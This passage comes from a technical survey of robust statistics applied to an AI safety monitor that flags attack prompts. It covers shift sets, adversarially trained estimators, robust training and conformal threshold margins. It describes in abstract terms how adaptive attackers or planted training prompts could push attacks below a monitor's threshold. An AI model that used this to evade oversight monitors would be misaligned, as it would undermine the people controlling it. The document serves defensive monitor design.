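| Total variation ball | ρ = 0.40 | 45% |

The general sets give higher bounds because they also contain shifts in which attackers choose the messages that the monitor misses. Weber and colleagues likewise note that, for label and covariate shift, a ball large enough to include the shift of interest also includes every other shift of that size. Builders who know what will change can get a much lower bound by describing that change directly, but the bound no longer holds if the long documents also become harder to recognise.

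Robust tests for f-divergence balls are typically minimax only for a single reading, but they can have a stronger guarantee over a different set. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2018), in *On the Equivalence of f-Divergence Balls and Density Bands in Robust Detection*, show that every pair of such balls has a matching pair of density bands, which are sets of distributions whose densities lie between two fixed curves. The two balls have the same least favourable distributions as the matching bands, and the same test is minimax over the bands for any fixed number of readings. A density ratio set is a density band with zero as the lower curve and B·p as the upper one.

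### Wasserstein balls

None of these sets handles fog well. Suppose a camera takes pictures of 10,000 pixels with independent normal noise, and fog dims each pixel by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A person would hardly notice this fog, but for pictures of the same scene, the total variation distance between the clear and foggy distributions exceeds 0.999999, which makes the bound e + ρ vacuous.

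A Wasserstein distance measures how far inputs must move to turn P into Q, using the pairing of inputs that requires the least movement. In a Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius r, no input moves further than r. A Wasserstein-1 ball limits the average movement and a Wasserstein-2 ball limits the root mean square, so both allow a few inputs to move a long way. If the average is limited to 0.01, for example, 1% of the inputs can move by 1. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, suggest a Wasserstein ball for tissue images from different hospitals, because a difference in imaging technique alters every image slightly.

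These sets also require the monitor's score to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most k times the distance an input moves. If no input moves further than r, no score changes by more than δ = kr, and only attacks that scored less than δ above the threshold can become new misses. But k is hard to compute for a large neural network. Weber and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks with a common type of unit, and that bounds that depend on smoothness quickly become vacuous as networks grow.

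The builders also need a sensible way to measure the distance between inputs, which is difficult for text. Changing one word can turn a harmless question into an attack, and translating an attack can change every word without changing its purpose.

### Lévy–Prokhorov balls

Light fog may affect every image from a camera, while a loose cable corrupts a few. Aolaritei and colleagues cover both with a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which a share ρ of the inputs may change arbitrarily and the rest may move by up to r. Setting r = 0 gives the total variation ball, and setting ρ = 0 gives the Wasserstein-∞ ball. The choice of which inputs change arbitrarily may depend on the inputs themselves, so the ball includes shifts made by an adversary who picks the inputs that do the most damage when changed.

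If the score is Lipschitz with constant k, a shift of this kind in the inputs produces the same kind of shift in the scores, with δ = kr in place of r and the same ρ. The builders then only have to analyse a distribution of single numbers, and they can include a margin for both δ and ρ in the threshold. They could instead assume a limit on how much the scores shift, which avoids calculating k, but δ and ρ would then be specific to this monitor, and the builders would have to justify them again after retraining.

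### The best procedure depends on the set

The average of several distance readings has no worst-case guarantee under Huber contamination. But Chao and Dobriban prove that, under Wasserstein-2 shifts of any radius, the average is exactly minimax for estimating the mean of a normal distribution with squared error. Least squares is likewise minimax for prediction in linear regression.

A constant offset shows why. If 1,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1 are all too long by 0.1, they look exactly like correct readings of a vehicle 0.1 further away, so no method can recognise the offset from the readings. The average has a root-mean-square error of 0.105 and the median about 0.108, since the median makes less efficient use of normal data. An adversary who can coordinate the changes can push all the readings in the direction in which their average already errs, which raises the average's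 error to 0.132.

A team that replaced the average with the median to protect against fog would lose some accuracy and gain no protection. The same change could keep the estimate usable if a cable came loose.

### When attacks are rare

A radius that is tiny over all traffic can still allow every attack to change. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks and all 100 change in kind, the distribution of all traffic shifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation, but the monitor's miss rate may reach 100%.

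The bound e + ρ still holds for the traffic as a whole, where e is now the share of all requests that are missed attacks. That share was 5 per million, and the bound allows it to rise to 105 per million. Only 100 requests per million are attacks, so the monitor could miss all of them and still satisfy the bound.

If attacks make up a fixed share π of the traffic, a radius of ρ for all traffic allows the distribution of attacks to move by up to ρ/π. To keep that movement within 5% here, the radius for all traffic would have to be 0.000005, or 5 requests in a million. Nobody could verify this by looking at ordinary traffic. A density ratio bound is less sensitive to rarity because, if attacks stay equally common, a bound of B for all traffic also holds among attacks. But no finite B covers attack methods that previously had zero probability.

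A bound on misses must cover a set of shifts around the distribution of attacks, and a bound on false alarms must cover a separate set around the distribution of harmless prompts.

### Justifying the radius

Data from P alone can't determine the radius. Two companies could have identical calibration data even though only one will face a new attack technique next month. Any formula that uses only the calibration data gives both companies the same radius, which is either too small for the one facing the new attack or larger than the other needs.

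Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information beyond the training sample. They also find that most existing error bounds require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Such a radius covers sampling error. If it equals 1/√n, it falls from 3.2% to 0.1% as the sample grows from 1,000 attacks to 1,000,000, but collecting more old attacks doesn't make next month's attackers more predictable.

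Past shifts are the most direct evidence. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of past forecast errors. The builders of the chatbot monitor could similarly measure how far each month's attack scores lay from the calibration scores. Suppose the largest distance in 12 months was 9%. If the next month is exchangeable with those 12 (every order of the 13 months is equally likely), the chance that its distance exceeds 9% is at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 past months. Exchangeability is plausible for weather if the seasons are treated alike, but much less so for attackers who learn from their failures.

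It helps to measure these distances between score distributions, which are easier to compare than input distributions. Weber and colleagues describe estimating Hellinger distances from data as largely an open problem for realistic inputs. The distance between two score distributions never exceeds the distance between the input distributions under total variation or any f-divergence. It is also enough to bound this monitor's errors, because the score alone decides whether there is an alarm.

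A team with no past shifts to learn from can look for variation within its own data. Cauchois and colleagues search for the regions of the input space where a model does worst and choose a radius large enough to keep the guarantee there. In one experiment, they considered regions containing at least a third of the data. They argue that future data may well shift as much as existing subgroups differ, and they acknowledge that the method is heuristic. They compute the radius from P, so applying it to Q depends on their assumption about future data.

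Experts have to fill the remaining gaps with arguments. An engineer may know that the camera switches off beyond a certain loss of contrast, which limits how much an image can change. A security team may be able to argue that long documents will make up less than half of all attacks because most attackers use a tool that sends short messages. Both arguments rest on facts that somebody else can check, unlike a statement such as "We chose ρ = 5% to be conservative."

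When nobody can defend a single radius, the builders can state the bound for a range of radii. For the chatbot monitor, the bound e + ρ is 10% at ρ = 5%, 15% at ρ = 10% and 25% at ρ = 20%. If the operator can tolerate a miss rate of 20%, the experts only have to judge whether a shift above 15% is plausible. Robust satisficing, a training method that Li and colleagues analyse, similarly fixes an acceptable loss, then limits how quickly the loss can grow beyond it as the distribution shifts. In their comparison, a fixed radius works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, and robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated.

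### Signs of a badly chosen set

If the error on new data exceeds the bound, the set was too small. The two simple bounds also give the minimum size of the shift. If a monitor's error rate was e and is now e′, then ρ must be at least e′ − e and B at least e′/e, apart from sampling error.

Cauchois and colleagues tested image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. The thresholds were chosen so that these sets would include the correct label 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but they did so only 88% of the time on a newer set of test images. The error rate was 12% instead of the guaranteed maximum of 5%, so ρ was at least 7% and B at least 2.4. On new images for the larger ImageNet collection, the error rate was 20%, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 10%. The researchers who collected the new images had carefully followed the original procedures,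 so a radius close to zero would have looked reasonable beforehand. A small rise in error wouldn't show that the shift was small, because data can change a lot without raising the error of one particular monitor.

Builders can run this check before deployment if they have batches of data from different periods. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius by how often the computed bound held on such batches, instead of by the usual criterion of lowest validation loss. The paper cautions that a bound can cover a batch's average loss even if the set used to compute it doesn't contain the batch's distribution.

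A set that is too large gives a useless bound. If the operator allows a miss rate of 5% and ρ is 6%, an adversary can give 6% of attacks the lowest possible score, so only a threshold that flags everything meets the limit. Chan and colleagues show that if a loss has no upper limit, any positive total variation radius makes the worst case infinite. A developer can therefore bound the miss rate over such a ball, but not the average damage from missed attacks unless the damage has a maximum. Chan and colleagues attribute this pessimism to assuming nothing about the shape of the distribution. For some families of distributions with a known shape and an unknown location, they prove that a suitable set is never wider than an interval based on Huber's estimator.

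The set may also have the wrong shape, and the builders can find this out by looking at the worst distribution in it. In the total variation example with long documents, 45% of the worst distribution is attacks selected only because the monitor misses them. An attacker who can test messages and see which get through might well produce this distribution. Fog could not produce it, so a team that wants a guarantee against fog would do better to limit how far each image moves.

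## Training an estimator or a detector for the worst case

Huber could derive his procedures by hand because he was estimating a single number or comparing two known densities. For most other shift sets, nobody can write down the best procedure, so researchers have tried to learn it. They train a model to have low error while an opposing model or a search algorithm selects distributions on which that error is high. A theorem about such a method may describe either the exact solution of the training problem or the model that training actually produces, which can be far from that solution.

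### Estimating a mean with an adversarial network

A simple kind of activation probe scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along the line from the mean activations of harmless training prompts to the mean activations of harmful ones. If someone has planted even 1% of the training prompts, either mean can be wrong by any amount, so the builders need a robust way to estimate it. For a mean with p coordinates, estimated from n prompts of which a fraction ε are planted, the minimax rate is max(p/n, ε²), but the classical procedures that reach this rate are far too slow when p is large.

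Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, looked for an estimator that ordinary neural-network software can compute. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two models with opposite objectives. The generator here just draws points from a normal distribution with mean η and unit variances. The discriminator D gives each point a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts D to give high numbers to the real data and low numbers to the generated points, and adjusts η to make the two as hard to separate as possible. The estimate of the mean is the η that solves

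$$\min_{\eta}\ \max_{D}\ \left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D(X_i)-\mathbb{E}_{N(\eta,I)}\,D(X)\right].$$

If D could be any function, the inner maximum would be the total variation distance between the sample and the generated distribution. That distance is always 1, because D could pick out exactly the n observed points. Gao and colleagues therefore restrict D, which turns the maximum into a lower bound on the distance. Their simplest discriminator is a logistic regression, which divides the space in two along a flat boundary when its weights are large.

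The solution is robust because contamination changes the average of any discriminator D by at most ε. So with unlimited data, no D can separate the data from the normal distribution around the true mean by more than ε. The normal distribution around the chosen η is at least as hard to separate from the data, so the two normal distributions differ by at most 2ε for every D. A flat boundary halfway between two means a distance a apart separates their distributions by 2Φ(a/2) − 1. This can be at most 2ε, so at ε = 5%, η is within 0.25 of the true mean, however many coordinates there are. The coordinate-by-coordinate median could be wrong by 0.66 with 100 coordinates.

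A finite sample adds an error of order √(p/n). Gao and colleagues prove that, if p/n and ε are small enough, the squared error of the exact solution is at most C·max(p/n, ε²) with high probability, for every true mean and every contamination. They don't give a value for C, so a builder can use the theorem to see how the error grows but not to put a number in a guarantee.

### The exact solution and the trained one

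In practice, training alternates between small gradient steps for D and for η, which can lead away from the solution. Suppose 80% of the data lie around 1 and 20% around 10, and η starts at 1. The discriminator assigns higher numbers to larger values because the outliers lie on that side, and η rises in response. Once η has passed most of the data, the best discriminator would slope the other way. But D changes only in small steps, and the small changes that improve it make its existing slope steeper, so η continues to rise.

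The same failure occurred in simulations with 50,000 points, 100 coordinates and a true mean of zero. The outliers were centred on 5 in every coordinate, so their centre was 50 away from the true mean. The table gives each estimate's distance from the true mean. The values for the average and the median follow from the set-up, and those for the two GANs are averages over ten runs by Gao and colleagues.

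| Contaminated share | Average | Median by coordinate | Total variation GAN | Jensen–Shannon GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.66 | 1.29 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 1.40 | 4.45 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 3.19 | 10.57 | 0.06 |

The published training algorithm starts from the coordinate-wise median, so training the total variation GAN made the estimate worse. At 20%, the estimate ended up further from the truth than the plain average, although the GAN's exact solution provably reaches the minimax rate.

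The Jensen–Shannon GAN in the last column uses the original GAN objective, which replaces D and 1 − D with their logarithms. It needs a hidden layer. Gao and colleagues prove that, under this objective, a logistic discriminator cannot distinguish two sets of points exactly when its input features have the same average in both. Without a hidden layer, those features are the coordinates, so the solution is the average of the data. In a one-dimensional test with 20% outliers, the estimate followed the average as the outliers moved away.

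A hidden layer of sigmoid units replaces the coordinates with features between 0 and 1, so a distant outlier can change a feature's average only slightly, much as clipping limits the effect of a bad reading in Huber's estimator. With one such layer, the exact solution again reaches the minimax rate. The proof also requires a cap on the discriminator's output weights that depends on ε. Gao and colleagues left the cap out of their experiments because it made no apparent difference, so the procedure they tested differs slightly from the one in the theorem.

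Across six kinds of contamination, the largest error of the Jensen–Shannon GAN rose roughly linearly, from 0.15 at ε = 5% to 0.33 at 20%. The largest error at 20% came from the least conspicuous contamination, with outliers only 0.2 away in each coordinate. The plain average would have been off by 0.40 there, so the GAN was only slightly better. The maximum over six contaminations is only a lower bound on the true worst case, because another kind could cause a larger error.

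Iterative filtering removes points until the sample's moments look right. It provably comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimax rate in a reasonable computing time, and the proof covers the estimate the algorithm returns. In a comparison with 5% outliers at 0.5 in each coordinate, its error was 0.053, while the two GANs had errors of 0.091 and 0.139. With 20% outliers at 5 in each coordinate, the Jensen–Shannon GAN had an error of 0.053, against 0.147 for filtering. Filtering also had to be given ε, which the GANs did not require.

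The GAN has another advantage over Huber's estimator, which assumes that the shape of the clean data is known. A version with a more flexible generator reaches the same rate for all elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and some distributions so heavy-tailed that they have no mean. But the GAN's error depends on tuning. With 5,000 points, it rose from 0.19 to 0.34 when the hidden layer grew from 2 units to 20.

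These methods protect against planted training data. A probe built from robust averages works about as well as it would have without the planted prompts, but it can still miss a new kind of attack after deployment.

### Learning an estimator by playing the game

The GAN searches for one good estimate from one contaminated sample. A more ambitious approach has a computer play Huber's game between statistician and nature to learn a rule that turns any sample into an estimate. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) does this for families of distributions with an unknown parameter θ. The risk of an estimator at θ is its average loss when θ is the true value, and R* is the smallest possible worst-case risk.

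In each round, nature looks for the θ at which the statistician's earlier estimators had the highest total risk, after adding a random perturbation to the total. The randomness gives a distribution over values of θ. The statistician replies with the Bayes estimator for that distribution, which has the lowest average risk under it. After T rounds, the method averages all the estimators. If the loss is convex, the worst-case risk of this average is at most

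$$R^*+C\,\frac{d^{3/2}L}{\sqrt T}+\text{the error of the two searches},$$

where d is the number of parameters, L limits how fast the risk changes with θ, and C is a constant. Unlike the GAN theorem, this one covers the computed estimator, as long as both searches are accurate.

The method also returns an approximately least favourable distribution of θ, which can be used to check the result. No estimator can have a worst-case risk below the lowest average risk achievable against that distribution. R* therefore lies between this lower bound and the learned estimator's worst-case risk. The difference between the two, called the duality gap, is the most by which the estimator's worst-case risk could still be reduced.

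One test problem was to estimate ten numbers from one noisy observation of each, when the vector of true values has a length of at most 1.5√10, or about 4.7. The worst-case total squared error is 10 if we use the observations unchanged, 7.93 for the James–Stein estimator, a classical method that pulls all the estimates towards zero, and 6.92 if we multiply every observation by 0.69. The learned estimator had 6.80, with a duality gap of 0.07, so it was only 0.12 better than multiplying by a constant.

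For a smaller limit of √10, statisticians know an exact minimax estimator, which can be used to check the numerical accuracy. That estimator's measured worst-case risk was 4.86, and the learned estimator's was 4.75. No estimator can have a lower worst-case risk than a minimax estimator, so the difference of 0.11 must come from numerical error. Numerical error could also explain most of the learned estimator's advantage over the multiplication rule.

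These searches were accurate because the problem is the same in every direction, so nature's move is only a choice of the vector's length. For estimating covariance matrices and entropy, *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* uses neural networks to find the statistician's reply and a general-purpose search to find nature's move. The paper acknowledges that these heuristics have no guarantees.

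### Learned procedures on simulated and real data

Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020), in *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, use neural networks for both players from the start. One network takes an entire data set as input and predicts the outcome for a new case. Another generates the distributions from which the algorithm simulates data sets. Each iteration has two steps:

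1. The algorithm draws a distribution and a data set from it, measures the squared prediction error, and changes the predictor's weights to lower that error.
2. It repeats the draw and changes the generator's weights to raise the error.

Luedtke and colleagues show that if the worst case is taken over finitely many distributions and the risk is smooth, a variant of this procedure converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. Such a point is nearly minimax only under a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't meet.

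The simulations suggest that this limitation has practical effects. One tested a linear regression with 100 observations and ten features, only one of them relevant. When the true coefficient was as large as the model allowed, the network trained on samples of 100 had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the lasso, a standard regression method that favours few features. When the coefficient could be smaller, the network's error was 0.11 and the lasso's was still 0.06. A network trained on samples of 500 had an error of only 0.07 in that second test, although the first network had been trained for the sample size used. Luedtke and colleagues conclude that training may have reached a poor equilibrium. In one simulation with nonlinear effects, the network trained on samples of 100 had an error of 1.20, about twice the standard method's 0.59, but in others its error was less than half the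 standard method's.

They also tested their networks on three real data sets, which covered the toxicity of chemicals to fish, the noise of aerofoils and the resistance of yachts. These data did not come from the models used in training, so they are a better guide to performance outside the assumed set. The networks trained for linear models tended to do worse than the lasso. Those trained for nonlinear models did poorly on the fish and aerofoil data but well on the yacht data. A weighted combination of all four networks always had the lowest or second-lowest error of the eight methods compared. But the weights came from cross-validation on the real data, so ordinary fitting contributed to this result as well as worst-case training.

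Minimax training can also waste effort on distributions that nobody considers plausible. Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, address this by letting the user constrain how likely various possibilities are. Their method minimises the worst average risk over all probability assignments that satisfy those constraints. Suppose the chatbot's security team puts the probability that long documents stay below half of all attacks at 90% or more. The monitor's miss rate is at most 13% in that case and at most 23% otherwise, so its worst average miss rate is 0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 23% = 14%. Because this limit applies to an average over possible futures, the operator may still face one in which the monitor misses 23% of attacks.

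Qiu and Luedtke compute the estimator by solving the game on a finite collection of distributions, then adding more distributions and solving it again. Under their conditions, the solutions approach the best one as the collection grows. Each round requires solving the current game, which is again hard to ensure with a neural network. They advise giving the network the output of existing estimators as an input, so that the result should be useful even if the optimisation goes badly.

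### Training a monitor on reweighted examples

For detectors, the usual way to train for the worst case is distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss ℓ over the training examples. The robust version minimises the highest average over the shift set 𝒰:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(w;X,Y)\big],$$

where w stands for the monitor's weights. In practice the computer gives each example a weight, increases the weights of examples with high losses as far as 𝒰 permits, and then updates the monitor on the weighted data. If 𝒰 limits the density ratio to 10, this means minimising the average loss over the worst tenth of the examples.

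Such training may change nothing for the general shift sets of the previous section. The worst-case miss rate was e + ρ for a total variation ball and B·e for a density ratio set. Both increase with e and depend on nothing else about the monitor, so the monitor with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* proved this for f-divergence balls in general and concluded that the robust classifier is then the one that best fits the training distribution.

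A more specific set can lead to a different choice. Suppose the builders can choose between two monitors with the same false-alarm rate, and 10% of attacks under P are long documents.

| Miss rate | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 3% | 6% |
| Long documents | 23% | 12% |
| Nominal distribution P | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Worst case, total variation ball with ρ = 5% | 10.0% | 11.6% |
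| Worst case, any mix of the two lengths | 23% | 12% |

Ordinary training and robust training with the total variation ball both favour A. Robust training over all mixes of lengths favours B, which does 1.6 percentage points worse than A if nothing changes. The benefit of choosing B depends on the builders correctly guessing that the mix of lengths is what will change.

A network with enough weights can classify all its training examples correctly with high confidence. Every loss is then close to zero, and so is every weighted average of the losses. The robust objective is therefore about equally low for a network that recognises long documents in general and for one that has memorised the 100 in the training data, so a low robust training loss doesn't bound the worst-case error. To get a bound, the builders need to test the monitor on attacks that they kept out of training. If monitor B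 misses 12 of 100 held-out long documents that contain attacks, they can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate on such documents is at most about 19%. Certificates for wider sets of shifts take more work.

Distributionally robust optimisation also conflicts with protection against corrupted training data. It increases the influence of observations that fit badly, because they may become common, whereas Huber's estimator limits their influence because they may be wrong. If 5% of the training examples are mislabelled and have the highest losses, training on the worst tenth gives them half of the total weight. Builders who suspect bad labels should clean the data, or use a loss that limits each example's effect, before they train for a shift.

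### Robust tests built from samples

Another approach applies Huber's theory to samples instead of known densities. Suppose a sensor gave the readings 0, 1 and 2 in the harmless state and 3, 4 and 5 in the harmful state. The samples share no values, so the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite at each observed reading and undefined everywhere else. A Wasserstein-1 ball around each sample avoids this problem because it includes distributions that shift probability from the observed readings to other values.

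Let the radius be 1/6, so that readings may move by up to 1/6 on average. In the worst case, half of the probability at 2 moves up to 3, and half of the probability at 3 moves down to 2. Each shift moves a probability of 1/6 over a distance of 1, which is the full 1/6 allowed. The two distributions now overlap by 1/3, so the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1/3.

A randomized test reaches this limit, with a worst-case rate of 17% for each error. It never raises an alarm for readings up to 2, always raises one for readings of 3 or more, and in between does so with a probability that increases steadily from 0 to 1. A fixed threshold at 2.5 has a worst-case rate of 33% for each error, because the shift can move every reading of 2 or 3 just across it. A robust test may have to decide some cases at random, as with the Kullback–Leibler balls that Gül studied.

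With more readings, a computer can find the least favourable pair by convex optimisation, which has no misleading local solutions. It can also place both distributions entirely on the observed readings, which keeps the problem finite. But the pair then determines the test only at those readings, so the designer needs another rule, such as the steady rise above, for the values in between.

The guarantee covers distributions close to the sample, so the radius must include both the distance from the sample to P and the distance from P to Q. For p-dimensional data with no special structure, the distance from the sample to P shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/p) when p exceeds 2. With ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as much data. The method is therefore much better suited to a monitor's scores, which are single numbers, than to its inputs.

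### Markov monitors with learned intervals

The runway monitor of Skurka and colleagues uses a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and each state produces noisy observations. The monitor reports the highest risk that its learned probability intervals allow, so if all the true probabilities lie in their intervals, the reported risk can't be below the ideal monitor's estimate. This is a worst-case guarantee in the classical sense, and the shift set consists of all the Markov models that fit inside the intervals.

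Whether the true probabilities do lie inside depends on how the intervals are learned. Each one starts almost as wide as possible, say from 1% to 99%, with a strength n₀ that acts like a number of earlier samples. If the simulated system then visits a state N times and makes a certain transition k times, each end of the interval moves according to

$$\text{new end}=\frac{n_0\times\text{old end}+k}{n_0+N}.$$

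The full method uses a smaller strength when new data conflict with the old interval. With a strength of 10, 990 visits and 99 transitions, the interval becomes 9.9% to 10.9%, which is too narrow. If the true probability is 10%, about 18% of samples contain 90 or fewer transitions, and the upper end of the interval then falls below the true value. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The convergence proof applies only in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't ensure that the intervals contain the true probabilities when the data are finite.

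The interval monitors were nevertheless cautious in most experiments. On a benchmark with two moving robots, an ordinary monitor, which learns a single value for each probability, underestimated the ideal risk in almost half of the test runs, while the interval monitor hardly ever did. On another benchmark, the ordinary monitor sometimes rated a high risk as low in rare situations that the learner had seldom seen. The interval monitor's estimate stayed high because its intervals were still wide there. Lowering the threshold would also make an ordinary monitor more cautious, but everywhere, including where the model is already accurate.

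The learning procedure compares the highest and lowest risk that the intervals allow for each of a set of test runs, then simulates more runs around those where the two differ most. On one benchmark, this gave an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. Intervals make the estimates safer but slower, at about 20 milliseconds each on a model with 2,161 states, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for single probabilities. The computation for the largest model, with 21,520 states, didn't finish within 12 hours.

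The intervals represent uncertainty about the simulator, which is their main weakness under distribution shift. They narrow as simulated data accumulate, even if ground vehicles will brake more slowly on ice next winter. The experiments drew training and test runs from the same simulated systems, so they don't show how the monitors perform after such a change. Builders could widen the intervals by an amount an expert on winter braking can justify, and the proof of caution would then cover every model inside the wider intervals.

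### Which of Huber's conditions survive

Huber assumed that the clean distribution is known exactly. The flexible GAN needs only the distribution's general form, and sample-based methods replace the distribution with data but require a larger radius. The learned estimators of Luedtke and colleagues rely on a stricter version of the assumption, because they train on simulated data and have no guarantee if the real data come from outside the simulated family.

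All of the methods still need a limit on the shift. The GAN can run without a value for ε, but its error bound still contains ε. In distributionally robust optimisation, the limit is part of the training objective, so changing it requires retraining.

Huber's test also has the same least favourable pair at every threshold and for every number of readings. A network trained for the worst case doesn't generally have this property. Suppose the builders of the chatbot monitor train it against the attacks that most increase its average loss. If the operator later raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the most damaging attacks may be different ones, which scored well above the old threshold but fall just below the new one.

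## Setting the alarm threshold for a bounded shift

Builders can bound a monitor's miss rate without analysing how they trained it. They need the finished monitor's scores on a set of held-out attacks, and a limit on how much the scores of future attacks may differ from these. The standard method, split conformal prediction, sets a threshold by ranking the held-out scores. Builders then lower the threshold by a margin to allow for shift.

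### Ranking the scores of held-out attacks

The builders of the chatbot monitor sort the scores of their 1,000 calibration attacks and set the threshold at the k-th lowest. Now suppose another attack arrives from the same source. If all 1,001 attacks are exchangeable, so that every order is equally likely, the new one has the same chance of taking each of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it scores below the k-th lowest calibration score, which means that it takes one of the k lowest places. With n calibration attacks,

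$$\Pr(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Tied scores can only lower this probability, because a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm. For a target of 5%, k can be at most 0.05 × 1,001 = 50.05, so the threshold is the 50th lowest score and the bound is 4.995%. The earlier examples used the 51st lowest score as the threshold, which gives a bound of 5.09%, slightly above the target.

The argument holds however the monitor works and however its scores are distributed, even if it scores prompts at random. A random monitor, though, would raise an alarm on about 95% of harmless prompts. A better monitor has the same bound with fewer false alarms. The builders have to finish the monitor before they look at the calibration scores. If they adjust it until those 1,000 attacks score well, a new attack is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among them.

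Independent draws from P are exchangeable, but exchangeability is hard to verify and often fails in practice (Correia and Louizos, 2025, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*). It fails, for example, when attackers adapt to the monitor.

### A margin for shifted scores

Aolaritei and colleagues extend the method to Lévy–Prokhorov balls, in which a share ρ of the scores may change arbitrarily and the rest by at most δ. They follow the usual convention of conformal prediction, in which high scores are the problem. Let F(q) be the share of scores under P that are no higher than q, which they call the coverage at q. The β-quantile is the lowest value with a coverage of at least β. Over all distributions in the ball,

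$$\text{worst-case coverage at } q = F(q-\delta)-\rho,$$

$$\text{worst-case } \beta\text{-quantile} = \mathrm{Quant}(\beta+\rho)+\delta .$$

The coverage formula follows from considering an adversary who wants to push as many scores as possible above q. A change of at most δ is enough for any score above q − δ. The remaining scores, a share F(q − δ) of the total, can only pass q through arbitrary changes, which the adversary can make to at most a share ρ of all scores. At least a share F(q − δ) − ρ therefore stays at or below q. The adversary can get as close to this limit as desired by raising every score by δ and then moving a share ρ from below q to above it, so no better bound is possible for this set of shifts.

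The quantile formula follows from the coverage formula. Worst-case coverage of β requires F(q − δ) to be at least β + ρ. The smallest such q − δ is the (β + ρ)-quantile under P, so q is that quantile plus δ.

For a monitor, the dangerous attacks are those with low scores, so both formulas have to be reversed. If G(t) is the share of attacks under P that score below t, then the worst-case miss rate at a threshold T is G(T + δ) + ρ. An attack that scored at least T + δ can't fall below T through a small change, and arbitrary changes can add at most ρ to the misses. Combining this with the ranking argument gives the threshold for a target miss rate α:

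$$k=\big\lfloor(\alpha-\rho)(n+1)\big\rfloor,\qquad T=s_{(k)}-\delta ,$$

where s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest calibration score and the brackets mean rounding down.

For the chatbot monitor with α = 5% and ρ = 2%, (0.05 − 0.02) × 1,001 is 30.03, so the builders take the 30th lowest score instead of the 50th and subtract δ. (The paper's simplified formula rounds more cautiously and gives the 29th.) If the 30th lowest score is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.03, the threshold is 0.28. If 2% of harmless prompts score at least 0.28, the operator has 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

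At ρ = 5%, k is zero, so the monitor must raise an alarm on everything. More calibration data wouldn't help, because α − ρ would still be zero. The operator would have to accept a higher miss rate or justify a smaller ρ. With a target miss rate of 10%, for example, the threshold could be set at the 50th lowest score.

Limiting false alarms also requires a margin above the harmless scores. Suppose the builders have 10,000 harmless calibration prompts, want a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, and allow for ρ = 1% among harmless prompts. The threshold must be at least δ above the 100th highest harmless score and at least δ below the 30th lowest attack score. Unless that attack score is at least 2δ higher than that harmless score, no threshold meets both requirements, and the builders need a better monitor or a narrower claim.

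### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The conformal bound limits the miss rate averaged over calibration samples as well as new attacks. If many teams each drew 1,000 attacks from P and used the 50th lowest score as the threshold, their miss rates would average just under 5%, but slightly less than half of the teams would have a miss rate above 5%. An operator who deploys only one monitor may want more assurance.

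The builders can keep the 5% target by choosing a lower threshold instead of accepting a higher limit. They can find that threshold with the calculation that gave the 6.3% limit in the first section. The table gives the threshold's rank among the 1,000 attack scores, before δ is subtracted.

| Arbitrary share ρ | Miss rate at most 5% on average | Miss rate at most 5% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
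| 0% | 50th lowest | 39th lowest |
| 1% | 40th | 30th |
| 2% | 30th | 21st |
| 3% | 20th | 13th |
| 4% | 10th | 5th |
| 5% | alarm on everything | alarm on everything |

More data narrows the gap between the two columns by making the calibration sample more representative of P, but it does not change the effect of ρ.

### Using more specific knowledge of the shift

Suppose the builders expect long documents to rise from 10% to 15% of attacks, while the mix of attacks within each length stays the same. The total variation distance is 5%, so the margin above would require an alarm on everything. But the monitor's miss rate at the original threshold would rise only to 6%. If the builders use what they know about the shift, they can choose a much higher threshold than the margin requires.

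If they know the density ratio, they can reweight the calibration attacks. Each long document gets a weight of 15/10 = 1.5 and each short message a weight of 85/90 = 0.944, for a total weight of 1,000. They then choose a threshold so that the attacks below it, plus the new attack, have at most 5% of the total weight. At the original threshold, the monitor misses 27 short messages and 23 long documents, whose weight of 60 exceeds 5% of the total. Suppose 22 short messages and 18 long documents score below the 41st lowest score. Their weight is 47.8, and a new long document would bring it to 49.3 out of 1,001.5, or 4.9%, so the 41st lowest score is a valid threshold.

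Reweighting loses precision when the shift is large. If long documents rose to half of all attacks, each would have a weight of 5, and the 1,000 calibration attacks would give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

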